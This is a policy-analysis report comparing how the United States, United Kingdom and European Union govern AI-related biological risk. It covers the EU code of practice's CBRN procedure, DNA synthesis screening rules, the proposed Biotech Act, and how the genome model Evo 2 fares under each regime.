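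Larkfield considers a second-tier model unacceptable without safeguards, so it cannot release Osprey yet. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train Osprey to refuse some questions, filter inputs and outputs, or restrict some functions to vetted scientists. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them. If Larkfield plans to publish the weights, filters are of little use because anyone running their own copy can switch them off, and further training may undo the refusals. The code allows publication but requires Larkfield to justify it. After adding the safeguards, Larkfield repeats the assessment.

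Finally, Larkfield sends the AI Office a Model Report before release. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must compare Osprey with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test so that officials can read Osprey's answers instead of relying on scores. The code does not require Larkfield to get the AI Office's approval before release. After release, Larkfield must monitor how people use Osprey and give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days.

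A company's choice of measure can affect which safeguards its model needs. If Larkfield had defined its second tier by completed laboratory work, as in the Active Site trial, Osprey might well have stayed in the first tier and needed fewer safeguards. Either definition would be measurable, and Larkfield would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, but specialists disagree about which measure better indicates danger.

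### Good practice, or the companies' own rule?

Much of this procedure already existed in the leading companies' own policies. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework that tied safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities and treated CBRN as a category. Later versions distinguish helping people with basic training from giving more advanced help, much as the final code distinguishes lowering the barriers to an attack from increasing the harm it could cause.

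The drafters listed existing best practice among the first draft's sources, along with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those commitments included setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the companies reduced them. The first draft's "intolerable" tier uses the same word for the same idea, so the borrowing is well documented. But the British and South Korean governments had arranged the Seoul commitments, so the companies were not the only authors.

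METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was formerly called ARC Evals, was able to combine the code and companies' safety policies in one document without much trouble, which is another sign of how close the two are. The document is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from the code's third draft and secondarily from METR's own comparison of the companies' policies. The August 2025 version (METR, 2025) follows the same sequence as Larkfield's: assess the four main risks, decide whether each is acceptable, and add safeguards if it is not.

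Critics can reasonably argue that the companies wrote their own rule. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft "largely draws on" what companies already did or had promised to do. The code does not define, in numbers or words, how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and each company sets its own limit. In December 2024 the drafters wanted tiers on a comparable scale, but the final text does not require them. Two companies could therefore set different limits for the same ability, and the stricter one might lose customers. The companies also do most of the research on testing their models, so "state of the art" partly means what they already do.

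The code can be defended as good practice because regulators usually start from what the better firms already do, which they know is feasible. The firms were also not the only ones behind those practices, since ARC Evals was promoting policies of this kind in 2023, when most companies had none. The code also limits companies more than a voluntary policy, which they can rewrite whenever they like. A signatory must record any changes to its policy and the reasons for them, send the new version to the AI Office, keep it state-of-the-art and accept outside evaluators.

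The evidence supports the first argument when it comes to how much risk to accept, and the second when it comes to managing that risk. A signatory cannot ignore biological risk, test for it secretly or decide afterwards what counted as dangerous. But it does set its own threshold for acceptable risk, subject to any objections from the AI Office. The code has no common threshold partly because specialists have not yet agreed on a measure of uplift. A numerical threshold might have given a false sense of precision. Requiring signatories to report results on one shared test would not have, but the drafters did not include that requirement.

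### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

*GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, an article in a newsletter on the AI Act, counts 29 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and IBM. Fewer companies follow the CBRN rules, because most signatories have no model with systemic risk.

Meta did not sign the code but must still meet the Act's duties. If it releases a model above the threshold, it must assess the biological risk, but it may use a method other than the code's and defend it to the AI Office. The European Commission says signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways.

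Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have another year to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

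An information request is the mildest of these powers and the easiest to use. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Officials will usually start with a signatory's Model Report, and can ask for more samples or the details of a test. A request may also give them their first detailed look at how a company that hasn't signed the code handles biological risk. The Act protects confidential business information, so outsiders might not learn what the Commission asked or how the company answered.

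The companies also regularly discuss what the rules mean in a taskforce of signatories, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, two weeks before enforcement began. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the safety chapter was on the agenda. Like the provider workshops during the drafting, the taskforce gives companies a channel that biosecurity specialists do not have. It could affect practice as much as the drafting did, because officials and companies work out what words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" mean by discussing particular cases.

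### The biosecurity specialists the EU hired

Biosecurity specialists got a formal role only after the code was finished. In February 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, announced that the AI Office had chosen it to lead a three-year contract on CBRN risk. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio, which reviewed the transcripts of the Active Site trial, as the partner for expertise on biological threats and SaferAI as the partner for risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats and Equistamp for building evaluations.

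The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce threat scenarios and thresholds. It will also develop tests and a standard way of reporting CBRN results, assess how much models could help an attacker, and brief the Commission on new developments. This work could equip the AI Office to question a company's choices. If Larkfield told officials that its second tier began at 1.5 times the internet group's success rate, they could compare that with thresholds specialists had helped to set, and run their own tests. The contract may therefore restore some of the comparability that the drafters gave up, though the code does not oblige companies to adopt the consortium's thresholds.

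The arrangement resembles Britain's in 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce hired Gryphon Scientific and RAND before it had much biological expertise of its own. Being hired is also better evidence of influence than commenting on a draft, because the AI Office paid for the work and gave the contractors specific tasks. But the account comes from the winning bidder, whose announcement describes work that had not yet been done. The consortium is also small and drawn largely from organisations that already regard AI misuse as a serious danger. Scientists who think the risk is exaggerated, or who worry about losing access to useful tools, have no obvious place in it.

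The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then use its powers to investigate. Samwald and colleagues also gave the panel a role in the code's first step, which requires signatories to take account of information from the panel when they identify risks. A panel member with experience in virology could therefore influence how every signatory thinks about biological risk. However, the Act requires members to have expertise in AI and be independent of AI companies, and it reserves no places for biologists. A life scientist who knows little about AI would be unlikely to qualify, even though the panel may have to judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory.

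## DNA screening policy in the UK and the EU

The UK and the EU also have policies on screening DNA orders, though neither made screening part of its AI policy. The British government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025. The officials who wrote these texts did not run the AI Security Institute or the code of practice, and they mostly took advice from different people.

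### What the British guidance asks for

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). It applies to anyone in the UK who supplies, buys or passes on synthetic DNA or RNA, and to makers of benchtop synthesisers. Under the guidance, suppliers should collect each customer's name, address and purpose, plus at least one other piece of evidence, such as a publication record or a VAT number. They should ask customers to update these details at least every 18 months.

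Suppliers should also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides. If they find a sequence of concern, they should tell the customer and ask what it is for. If the answers don't settle their doubts, they should refuse the order and contact the Metropolitan Police. They should keep records for three years, compared with at least eight under the new American policy.

Buyers have fewer tasks. They should be open about who they are and what they plan to do, keep their own records of sequences of concern for three years, and give notice when they pass a benchtop machine to someone else.

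DSIT wants manufacturers to build screening into their machines and sell the more capable ones only to users they have checked. If a machine works only with the manufacturer's own chemicals, DSIT wants the manufacturer to check people who buy the chemicals, even if they got the machine before the guidance came out. The British guidance therefore partly covers older machines, which the American rules do not cover.

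The guidance is voluntary, but parts of it help to enforce binding laws. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who keeps or uses certain pathogens and toxins, including some of their DNA, must first notify the Home Office. An offence is punishable by up to five years in prison. DSIT tells suppliers to ask for proof of notification when an order contains a sequence covered by the Act. For some animal pathogens, they should ask for proof of a licence from the Health and Safety Executive.

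DSIT mentions AI only briefly as a reason for screening, listing it with easier access to synthetic DNA and the spread of expertise among the things that "may exacerbate the risks of engineering biology". The recommendations do not specifically address sequences designed by AI.

### Who advised DSIT

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (July 2025) says that DSIT issued the guidance on the recommendation of its Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. DSIT set up the panel in 2023 to bring in experts from industry, academia and think tanks. It meets quarterly and had met six times by the time of the report.

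The office that made the decision credits the panel only with recommending the guidance, and the report doesn't link any clause to a member of the panel. The only member it names is the chair, Lord Vallance, who was also the science minister, so the panel was partly an outside adviser and partly an arm of the department.

The American health department's revised guidance, HHS (2023), divides customers into institutions, principal users, end users and third-party vendors, and says suppliers should look for "sequences of concern". DSIT's guidance, published a year later, defines principal users, end users, third-party vendors and sequences of concern. Two governments would be unlikely to choose these terms independently, so DSIT's drafters probably also worked from the American text or something based on it. If so, the scientists and companies who influenced the American guidance also influenced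 the British one, even if they never spoke to a British official.

The AI Security Institute is part of DSIT, so the separation in Britain is between teams in the same department. DSIT directs questions about the screening guidance to its "responsible innovation" address. The 2025 report lists the guidance and the institute's chemical and biological testing as separate achievements, and there is no public record that the institute helped write the guidance. The panel had both subjects on its agenda, since its discussions informed DSIT's priorities, which included screening and the convergence of biology with AI.

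RAND is the clearest example of an outside adviser that has worked on both AI and DNA screening. It was a partner of the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and its European arm later led a study for DSIT on how far British suppliers and users had adopted the screening guidance. RAND Europe sent suppliers a questionnaire about their practices and what helped or hindered screening, and sent a second one to users.

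### Whether Britain will make screening compulsory

In July 2025 the UK government promised to implement the guidance over the next year, "including putting it on a statutory footing if deemed necessary and appropriate". A year later it had surveyed suppliers and users but had not decided whether to make the guidance law. The next annual report, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), gives no figure for how many suppliers screen and commits the government to deciding within 12 months. Keir Starmer's government, which published the report, has since left office, so its successor will have to decide.

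In the same report, the government separately promised to "scope options to legislate", when parliamentary time allowed, on matters including the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biology. This is a very early stage, but a resulting law could be Britain's first to deal directly with AI and biological risk. The AI Security Institute has a clearer role here than in screening, because the government expects the institute's next Trends Report to inform policy on AI and biology.

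As in the United States, the economic argument for a legal duty is that careful suppliers lose business to careless ones. RAND adds that orders can move to countries with weaker rules, and considers the uneven system more fragile now that AI makes it easier to design genetic sequences. However, guidance is easier to update than a law, and ministers have said they want to reduce new risks without holding back innovation and growth.

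Britain could probably also copy the American approach and make screening a condition of public research money. UKRI, the main public research funder, directs researchers to DSIT's guidance in its *Managing risks of research misuse policy*, but this reference attaches no condition to grants. UKRI has since updated its statement on research that others could misuse, according to the 2026 report.

### The EU's Biotech Act

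The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. It mainly aims to help European biotechnology companies, especially in health, through measures on investment, clinical trials and faster permits. Biosecurity is one of its seven pillars. The Commission's Directorate-General for Health and Food Safety led the work, while the AI Office, which ran the code of practice, is part of the digital policy department.

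According to a summary by AseBio (2026), the Spanish biotechnology industry association, the biosecurity chapter would create a category of "biotechnology products of concern", consisting of benchtop synthesisers and sequences of concern at least 50 nucleotides long. Only people with a legitimate need for these products could use them in the EU.

Suppliers would have to verify each customer's identity, record the sale, and use the customer's record, credentials and facilities to judge whether the need was real. They could skip the check if the customer had passed an equivalent one in the previous five years. Each member state would have a contact point for suspicious transactions and an authority to inspect suppliers. Fines could reach 5 per cent of turnover, compared with 3 per cent for providers of general-purpose AI models.

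The EU's definition of a sequence of concern would be broader than Britain's, which relies mostly on whether a sequence's closest match is a regulated organism or toxin. The EU's would also include sequences whose likely function would make a biological agent more harmful, even if they came from no listed organism. This approach is better suited to AI-designed sequences, which may do the same job as a listed sequence without looking much like it. It would be harder to apply, since predicting function from sequence is still uncertain.

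The definition also covers short pieces bought from the same supplier within 12 months that the customer could assemble into something dangerous, but not pieces bought from several suppliers. DSIT doesn't solve that problem in its guidance either, but asks companies, academics and think tanks to develop methods for doing so.

### AI in the Biotech Act

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) gives two reasons for its biosecurity rules. Biotechnology has become more accessible, which makes misuse easier, and national screening rules differ or don't exist, which raises companies' costs, distorts competition and weakens prevention. The Commission mentions AI in the same passage, but as something that European biotechnology should use more, and another of the Act's pillars is meant to encourage this.

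Another part of the biosecurity chapter addresses the dangers of AI. The Commission would appoint an Advisory Group on Biosecurity of up to 25 independent experts. According to AseBio, the group would monitor the capabilities and risks of AI models used in biology, write good practice for them, and issue alerts about suspect models that the AI Act does not cover. The Commission would monitor the systemic biological risk from these models and propose ways to reduce it. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, also lists AI models among the risks that the group would monitor.

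The group could fill a gap in the code of practice, whose safety chapter leaves out most biological design tools. It could warn about such a tool, but AseBio does not mention any power to make the developer test or withdraw it. Biosecurity specialists would also fit better in this group than on the AI Act's scientific panel.

The AI Office's role in the proposal is unclear. Commission departments normally consult one another before the Commission adopts a proposal, so the Office probably saw the text and may have commented on the clauses about AI models. The Commission has not credited the Office with any of those clauses.

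### Who answered the consultations

The Commission asked for views on the Act twice in 2025. A call for evidence in May and June drew 222 responses, about half of them from companies and business associations. A longer public consultation, which ran from August to 10 November, drew 359. The Commission published its proposal only five weeks after the consultation closed, so the earlier call was probably the better opportunity to influence the text.

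According to the European Commission's summary of the call, academic institutions and NGOs considered voluntary screening a threat to biosecurity because suppliers complied inconsistently. They and public authorities also complained of fragmented biosecurity rules, and small companies and NGOs mentioned dual-use risks. The proposal does what the academics and NGOs wanted, but they were far from the first to ask, so this is weak evidence that they persuaded the Commission. An opinion piece in Euronews (2023) had called for mandatory screening in the EU nearly five months before Biden's order, and unlike the Commission it gave AI-assisted bioterrorism as a reason.

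The Commission's summary has no separate category for synthesis companies or biosecurity bodies, so their answers are hard to identify. It attributes no view on screening to large companies or business associations. A synthesis company would make the Commission's argument about costs and fair competition, but the EU usually makes the same argument for any single-market law. AseBio expects the new duties to affect synthesis companies, makers of benchtop machines and contract laboratories, and raises no objection to the duties in its summary. It also notes that some companies working on biodefence could become eligible for special consideration in funding.

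Biosecurity specialists also used other channels. IBBIS, an international body that promotes screening standards, held a roundtable at the European Parliament with the Pandemic Action Network, Pour Demain and RAND Europe, in collaboration with the German MEP Hildegard Bentele (IBBIS's *Security and Competitiveness in Biotech*). The roundtable gave them access to someone who will help decide on the law. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, made a submission about manufacturing vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and biosecurity was the last of its four topics.

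Pour Demain had also taken part in the code of practice, so the two sets of advisers overlapped. The Commission's summary of the responses does not name individual companies, so it does not show whether any of the leading AI companies responded.

In January 2026 the European Parliament asked the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, for its opinion on the proposal, a compulsory step. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text before it can become law. They were probably still negotiating in late 2026, because EU laws of this length usually take well over a year.

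### The timing compared with the United States

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First guidance or rules** | Voluntary guidance in 2010 | Voluntary guidance in October 2024 | Binding law proposed in December 2025 |
| **Current position** | Policy of November 2026, in full effect from October 2027 | Guidance still voluntary; decision on a legal duty due by July 2027 | Proposal, probably still under negotiation |
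| **Who would have to comply** | Recipients of federal life-science money and their suppliers | Nobody | Everyone selling or using the products in the EU |
| **Checks on suppliers** | Government tests of screening | None | Inspections and audits by national authorities |
| **AI as a reason for screening** | Yes, in the 2023 order | Yes, as one of several | Not in the Commission's main argument, though the chapter covers AI models |

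The UK issued its screening guidance 14 years after the first American guidance but only six months after the 2024 American framework. It recommended that suppliers immediately start screening sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, two years before the American framework would have. The British standard was stricter, but suppliers did not have to follow it.

The EU started later but made a broader proposal, which would cover private buyers from the start. It had no earlier law on DNA screening, only related rules such as export controls. When the Commission published its proposal, the White House was four months late in replacing the American framework, and no bipartisan bill to cover the whole American market had yet reached the Senate.

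European suppliers with federally funded American customers will have to meet the new US standard by October 2027, possibly before their own governments require them to screen at all. Hopkins thinks such pressure could spread screening abroad without a treaty. British suppliers that sell to the EU would also have to follow the Biotech Act if it passes. In the year to July 2026, the two sides held a technical exchange that included screening, and DSIT says it wants to align its approach with its partners'.

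## Which differences in process explain the different emphases

The table compares how the United States came to focus on screening DNA orders, the United Kingdom on testing models and the European Union on risk management by providers.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who drafted** | White House staff and OSTP, with material from RAND for the 2023 order | The Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Security Institute's own staff | 13 independent experts, with the Commission's AI Office organising the work |
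| **Whom they consulted, and how** | Other agencies, by instruction; outsiders through testimony, briefings and comments | An advisory board, contractors and AI companies; later, scientists hired as staff | About a thousand participants, by form and online meeting; model providers also in separate workshops |
| **Who supplied the evidence** | AI companies, RAND, Gryphon Scientific's founder, and biosecurity advisers who had studied DNA orders since the mid-2000s | The institute itself, by testing models that companies lent it | Companies through their existing safety policies, commenters, and researchers such as RAND's |
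| **Legal lever** | Conditions on research grants; the Defense Production Act until January 2025 | None over AI companies, which cooperate by agreement | The AI Act, with fines |
| **What the policy covers** | DNA bought by federally funded researchers; until January 2025, reports on large models | Models that companies agree to have tested | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| **What it leaves out** | Private buyers of DNA; since January 2025, any duty on model developers | Any power to stop a release; DNA orders, which have separate voluntary guidance | Most biological design tools; DNA orders, which have a separate proposed law |

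All three governments now have some policy on orders for synthetic DNA and some arrangement for testing AI models, so the differences are narrower than usually described. Only the American government covered DNA orders in an AI policy, and it kept that part after dropping the rest of that policy.

### One genome model under three sets of rules

Evo 2, the genome model Hopkins used to show what American rules now miss, is a useful test of all three systems. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides of DNA. The model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and write new sequences as long as a small bacterial genome.

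A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (here, one nucleotide). Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The rule was meant for a different model design, but the result is close to the figure Hopkins gives.

Evo 2 was well over the 2023 American order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, so it was reportable on computation alone. Its smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion nucleotides, which implies about 1.0 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly the threshold.

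It is unclear whether the order's reporting duty covered Evo 2. The order required reports from "companies", and the Arc Institute, a non-profit, developed Evo 2 with Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia. According to CSIS, the developers announced the model on 19 February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The duty covered training in progress, so it may have applied while they were building the model, but there is no public sign that anyone filed a report.

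Officials would have learned from a report that the developers planned to publish the weights, though the report would not have stopped the release. They might also have learned that, as a precaution, the developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and had confirmed that the model was poor at predicting such sequences.

The threshold also had a gap. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* points out that a language model using 10^25 operations could be trained on every known protein sequence, about 7 billion of them, and its training data would still be mostly text. The model would be under the general threshold of 10^26 operations and exempt from the biological one.

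The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the code, explain which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or make images or video from text. Evo 2 easily meets the computation condition, but it generates DNA, so it would not normally qualify.

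The Commission chose language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and believes no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The Commission gives no biological example. The nearest is a model of "weather patterns or physical systems" trained with 10^24 operations, which is out of scope if it can do only that narrow set of tasks. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the usual test still counts if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

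Two legal analyses disagree about how broadly the present wording can be read. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the Commission never specified human language, so it could simply confirm that the languages of proteins and DNA qualify. Evo 2's developers seem to agree, since they call it a "language model". If the Commission refused, Hopkins would have it use the exception for general models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, studied ESM3, a family of protein models, and concluded that the Commission's reasons for the language condition make sense only for human language. Their reading seems better, because a DNA sequence does not communicate with a user in the way the Commission describes.

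Even if Evo 2 counted as general-purpose, it would have only basic duties, such as documentation. Stricter duties apply automatically above 10^25 operations, about four and a half times what Evo 2 used. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but only if the model is already general-purpose. The Act's criteria for designation, in Annex XIII, mention biological sequences, so lawmakers evidently had biological models in mind, but the Commission's later guidelines make that part of the annex hard to use.

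The Commission's reading has some merit, because the Act regulates general-purpose models and Evo 2 can't summarise a report or answer a question. It is also unsettled how dangerous biological models are. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call their ratings subjective and did not test them. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who in 2025 considered current biological tools unlikely to add to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues also seem to have one figure wrong. They say the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own account, gives about that figure for a version with 98 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, the small version would have taken less than 10^22, so the ESM3 that anyone can download probably fails the computation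 condition as well as the language one.

The exclusion is hard to defend as biosecurity policy, though, because the code's definition of CBRN risk includes models that increase the harm a skilled attacker could do, which is the main fear about design tools. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission revise the guidelines, which it can do alone, or that lawmakers amend the Act so that a model can be classified as having systemic risk without being general-purpose. They also mention export controls and the proposed Biotech Act.

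The UK's AI Security Institute can study Evo 2 without asking permission because the model's developers published its parameters, code and training data. It can also fine-tune the model, which it often cannot do with companies' chatbots. As a precaution, Evo 2 and the first Evo model were both trained without certain viral data. CSIS reports that users could get around this precaution in the first model by fine-tuning it on the missing data. By trying the same with Evo 2, the institute could measure how much protection the precaution gives.

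The institute would have difficulty testing biological design tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that red-teaming is better suited to chatbots. A tester can check a chatbot's advice against what experts already know, but fully testing a design tool could mean making something new and dangerous. The institute plans to rely on published experiments and expert opinion instead. If it found a problem, it could tell the developers, but nobody could recall copies already downloaded.

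### Who was heard on biological design tools

The order's drafters probably got the American threshold from an adviser who knew the field, though the adviser's name is not public. When Epoch AI examined biological models shortly after the order, it singled out one that exceeded the threshold of 10^23, a Chinese protein model at about six times that level, and found more than a dozen within a factor of ten of the threshold. The drafters had therefore set it near the top of what biologists were then building, a level that someone who followed only chatbots would be unlikely to guess.

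In Europe, specialists had raised the problem before the Commission consulted on its guidelines from 22 April to 22 May. Qureshi and colleagues report that Moulange, Nelson and Wünn of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in January 2025 that the Act struggled to accommodate specialised foundation models. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the working paper with the final guidelines, shows that the working paper set the threshold at 10^22 and already required a model to generate text or images. The Commission raised the threshold to 10^23 and kept a condition on the type of output.

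The Commission explained in a footnote why it raised the threshold. Its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not consider these models representative of what the Act should cover. This reasoning matches what university scientists would want, although the Commission credits nobody in the footnote. It would also count against including Evo 2, whose lead developer is a non-profit.

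Some specialists may not have known there was a problem. NTI's *Risky Business*, written while the 2023 American order was still in force, assumed that the EU's requirements for generative AI included biological design tools. Anyone who believed this had little reason to answer a consultation about definitions in May 2025. The advisers the Commission mentions are unnamed "other experts" and a pool of experts on classifying models that its own research centre set up.

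The American drafters seem to have heard from someone about biological design tools, and the British institute has created a post for a specialist in them. The Commission had a published warning but did not act on it, either because it disagreed or because nobody pressed the point.

### Who held the pen

The clearest support for this explanation is that other officials did the writing when the British and European governments turned to DNA orders. In Britain it was another team in the AI Security Institute's own department, and in the EU it was the health directorate. In the United States, OSTP deals with both AI and DNA screening, so White House staff could cover both in one executive order without handing either to another department.

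Who the individual writers were seems to matter much less. Two of the nine people who led the safety part of the EU code, Alexander Zacherl and Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped to set up the British institute, yet the code makes companies do the testing instead of giving government testers a central role. The two men may have strengthened the code's requirements for open-ended tests and outside evaluators. But the Act had already required providers to evaluate their models, and the drafters had no power to create a European testing institute.

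In the United States, Trump's depleted biosecurity staff still produced a stricter screening policy than Biden's, with the same funding condition. The loss of staff probably caused a delay, but it did not change the policy's direction.

An office's remit therefore explains much about which subjects are in an AI policy, but it doesn't explain why the subjects were divided as they were, and it can't explain why American officials dropped model reporting.

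### Who supplied the evidence

The choice of adviser cannot have had much effect on the three policies, because they differ even though all three drew on RAND's work. RAND advised on the American order, worked for the British Taskforce, and wrote the security levels that the EU's drafters borrowed.

The British government set up the Taskforce to evaluate models nearly a year before the institute published any biological results, so those results could not have led to the decision to test. At most, they have helped justify more testing, and an institute that gets its evidence from tests will naturally keep recommending them.

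The sources of evidence do help explain some details of each policy. The EU's drafters relied heavily on companies' existing practices, and the code lets each company define its own risk tiers. The sources may also explain why the policies neglect design tools. Most of the evidence officials received in 2023 concerned chatbots, which anyone can question in an afternoon. Amodei was describing his own company's models, and Casagrande's box of test tubes was based on a chatbot's recipe. Nobody could have staged as simple a demonstration with a genome model.

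The National Academies' study is a further reason for doubt. The government paid for the study, which gave officials good evidence on design tools from March 2025, but the policy on models still moved away from biology.

### The legal lever

The policy tool each government used explains well whom its rules cover. A president can attach conditions to grants without asking Congress, so American screening rules apply only to federally funded researchers. The EU's code can bind only providers of general-purpose models because the Act limits it to them. Testing by agreement requires no law, which suited the British government because it had none to rely on.

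The powers a government uses also affect how it treats AI models. When the United States was using the Defense Production Act, companies had to report to the government. After it stopped, American policy came to resemble Britain's, in which a government body tests whatever companies agree to share. Of the three, only the EU, which has a law, can now fine a company for failing to test.

But governments often chose not to use powers they had. Trump could still have used the Defense Production Act when he signed an order in June 2026 that made access to new models voluntary. British ministers could make screening a condition of public research funding, as the Americans did, or propose a law, but they have done neither. The EU used its single-market powers to regulate AI models in 2024 and to propose rules on DNA in the 2025 Biotech Act, so those powers could support either emphasis.

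Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office but renewed Biden's funding condition within four months. Legal form can't explain the difference, because both came from the same executive order and a new president could end either with a signature.

### Earlier policy

Screening had been an American policy for much longer than model reporting, which began with the 2023 order and lasted less than 15 months. Nobody outside the government had built a business or a profession around reporting. A permanent rule might have given it a firmer basis, but that rule was still a proposal when the requirement ended.

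The history also explains why the American government had a policy ready to include in an AI order in 2023, when neither Britain nor the EU had a comparable one.

However, the effect of a long history is hard to separate from other influences. Hopkins, in her 2026 article on screening, attributes its momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, industry's support for legal requirements, and biosecurity incidents. Any of these could have protected screening from a change of president even if the idea had been new. Trump's order of May 2025 was mainly about risky research on pathogens, a subject his supporters cared about for reasons unrelated to AI, and screening fitted easily into the order. There was no similar policy outside AI that could include reporting on AI models.

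A government doesn't need a long history of screening policy to develop screening rules. The EU had no screening law and proposed one broader than the American policy. The British guidance borrowed American terms, so a government can also draw on another government's earlier policy. Earlier policy explains the timing and survival of American screening well, but it explains much less about why the EU would cover private buyers and the United States does not.

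### Where the companies are based

Most leading developers of general-purpose models are American, and American governments have been protective of them. Trump put off his 2026 order partly because he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, and the US Mission complained to the Commission about the code. European officials were writing rules mostly for foreign companies. Britain has depended on the cooperation of American developers and has avoided regulating them.

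The main difficulty with this explanation is that US policy changed while the companies' location did not. Biden required the companies to report in October 2023, and Trump removed that requirement in January 2025. A bipartisan bill of November 2026 would make testing compulsory for them again.

The EU regulates European AI developers as well as foreign ones. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, has to follow the same rules as OpenAI, and the Commission refused to pause the AI Act when European chief executives asked. Britain also had a domestic developer it could regulate or protect, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the government signed a research agreement with the company instead.

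Whether the affected companies want a rule seems to matter more than where they are based. Several of the best-known synthesis companies are American, yet the US government has imposed steadily stricter conditions on them. They mostly welcomed this because they wanted their competitors held to the same rules. AI companies were more divided about rules on models, and those that objected had access to the President. Company preferences don't explain the neglect of design tools, though, since no company is known to have asked the Commission to leave them out.

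### What published comparisons have found

Published comparisons mostly cover the rules themselves, so they are of limited help in choosing between the five explanations. The most relevant is Hopkins's article, which compares American screening with British, European and New Zealand efforts. She argues that access to American customers could spread screening abroad. This is an economic reason why screening policies might converge, which would make the differences in process matter less over time. The argument works only for DNA, because when anyone can download a genome model, there is no sale in which an American buyer could demand compliance.

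*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026) compared 14 American and 4 British policy instruments with the risks of protein engineering tools. It found both sets fragmented and focused mostly on what happens after a model has produced a design. It also found that the United States had not replaced the biosecurity provisions of the 2023 order with anything equivalent. The paper came from a weekend-style research competition, so its count is rough. Its main finding fits the Evo 2 example, in which an American user would now face no compulsory check until ordering DNA.

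Thresholds have attracted more careful attention. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats training computation as a way to identify models that deserve more scrutiny, and discusses whether to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. Biological models make that question urgent, since Epoch AI found that their training computation had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* also puts Evo 2 and ESM3 in the same "general-purpose" category as leading chatbots, whereas the Commission apparently does not consider them general-purpose. Experts in classifying models disagree about that term, on which the EU's rules depend, so the Commission's choice was not purely technical.

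### The limits of three cases

Three governments are too few to separate five explanations. The United States has the longest history of screening, a president who can act by order, and most of the leading AI companies, and any of these could explain why it differs from the other two. Comparisons within a government help because its constitution and companies stay the same, but other factors still change. In Washington, the president, the party in power and the staff all changed on the same day. British and European officials took up DNA orders in a new office but also at a later date, when they had the American framework of April 2024 as an example to follow.

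The cases are not independent, either. When governments share advisers and borrow from one another, a similarity between them is weaker evidence that they faced the same pressures.

The emphases also change over time. In November 2023 the American government appeared to be stressing both DNA orders and AI models, and only the revocation made screening look like its main approach. If Congress passes the November 2026 bill and the EU adopts the Biotech Act, the usual summary of the three emphases will be out of date again.

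Least is known about the private part of each consultation. Early drafts of the 2023 order would show when the threshold for biological models first appeared, and the advice behind them might show who suggested it. The answers to the Commission's spring 2025 consultation would show whether biosecurity specialists asked the Commission to cover genome models and were turned down, or did not ask.
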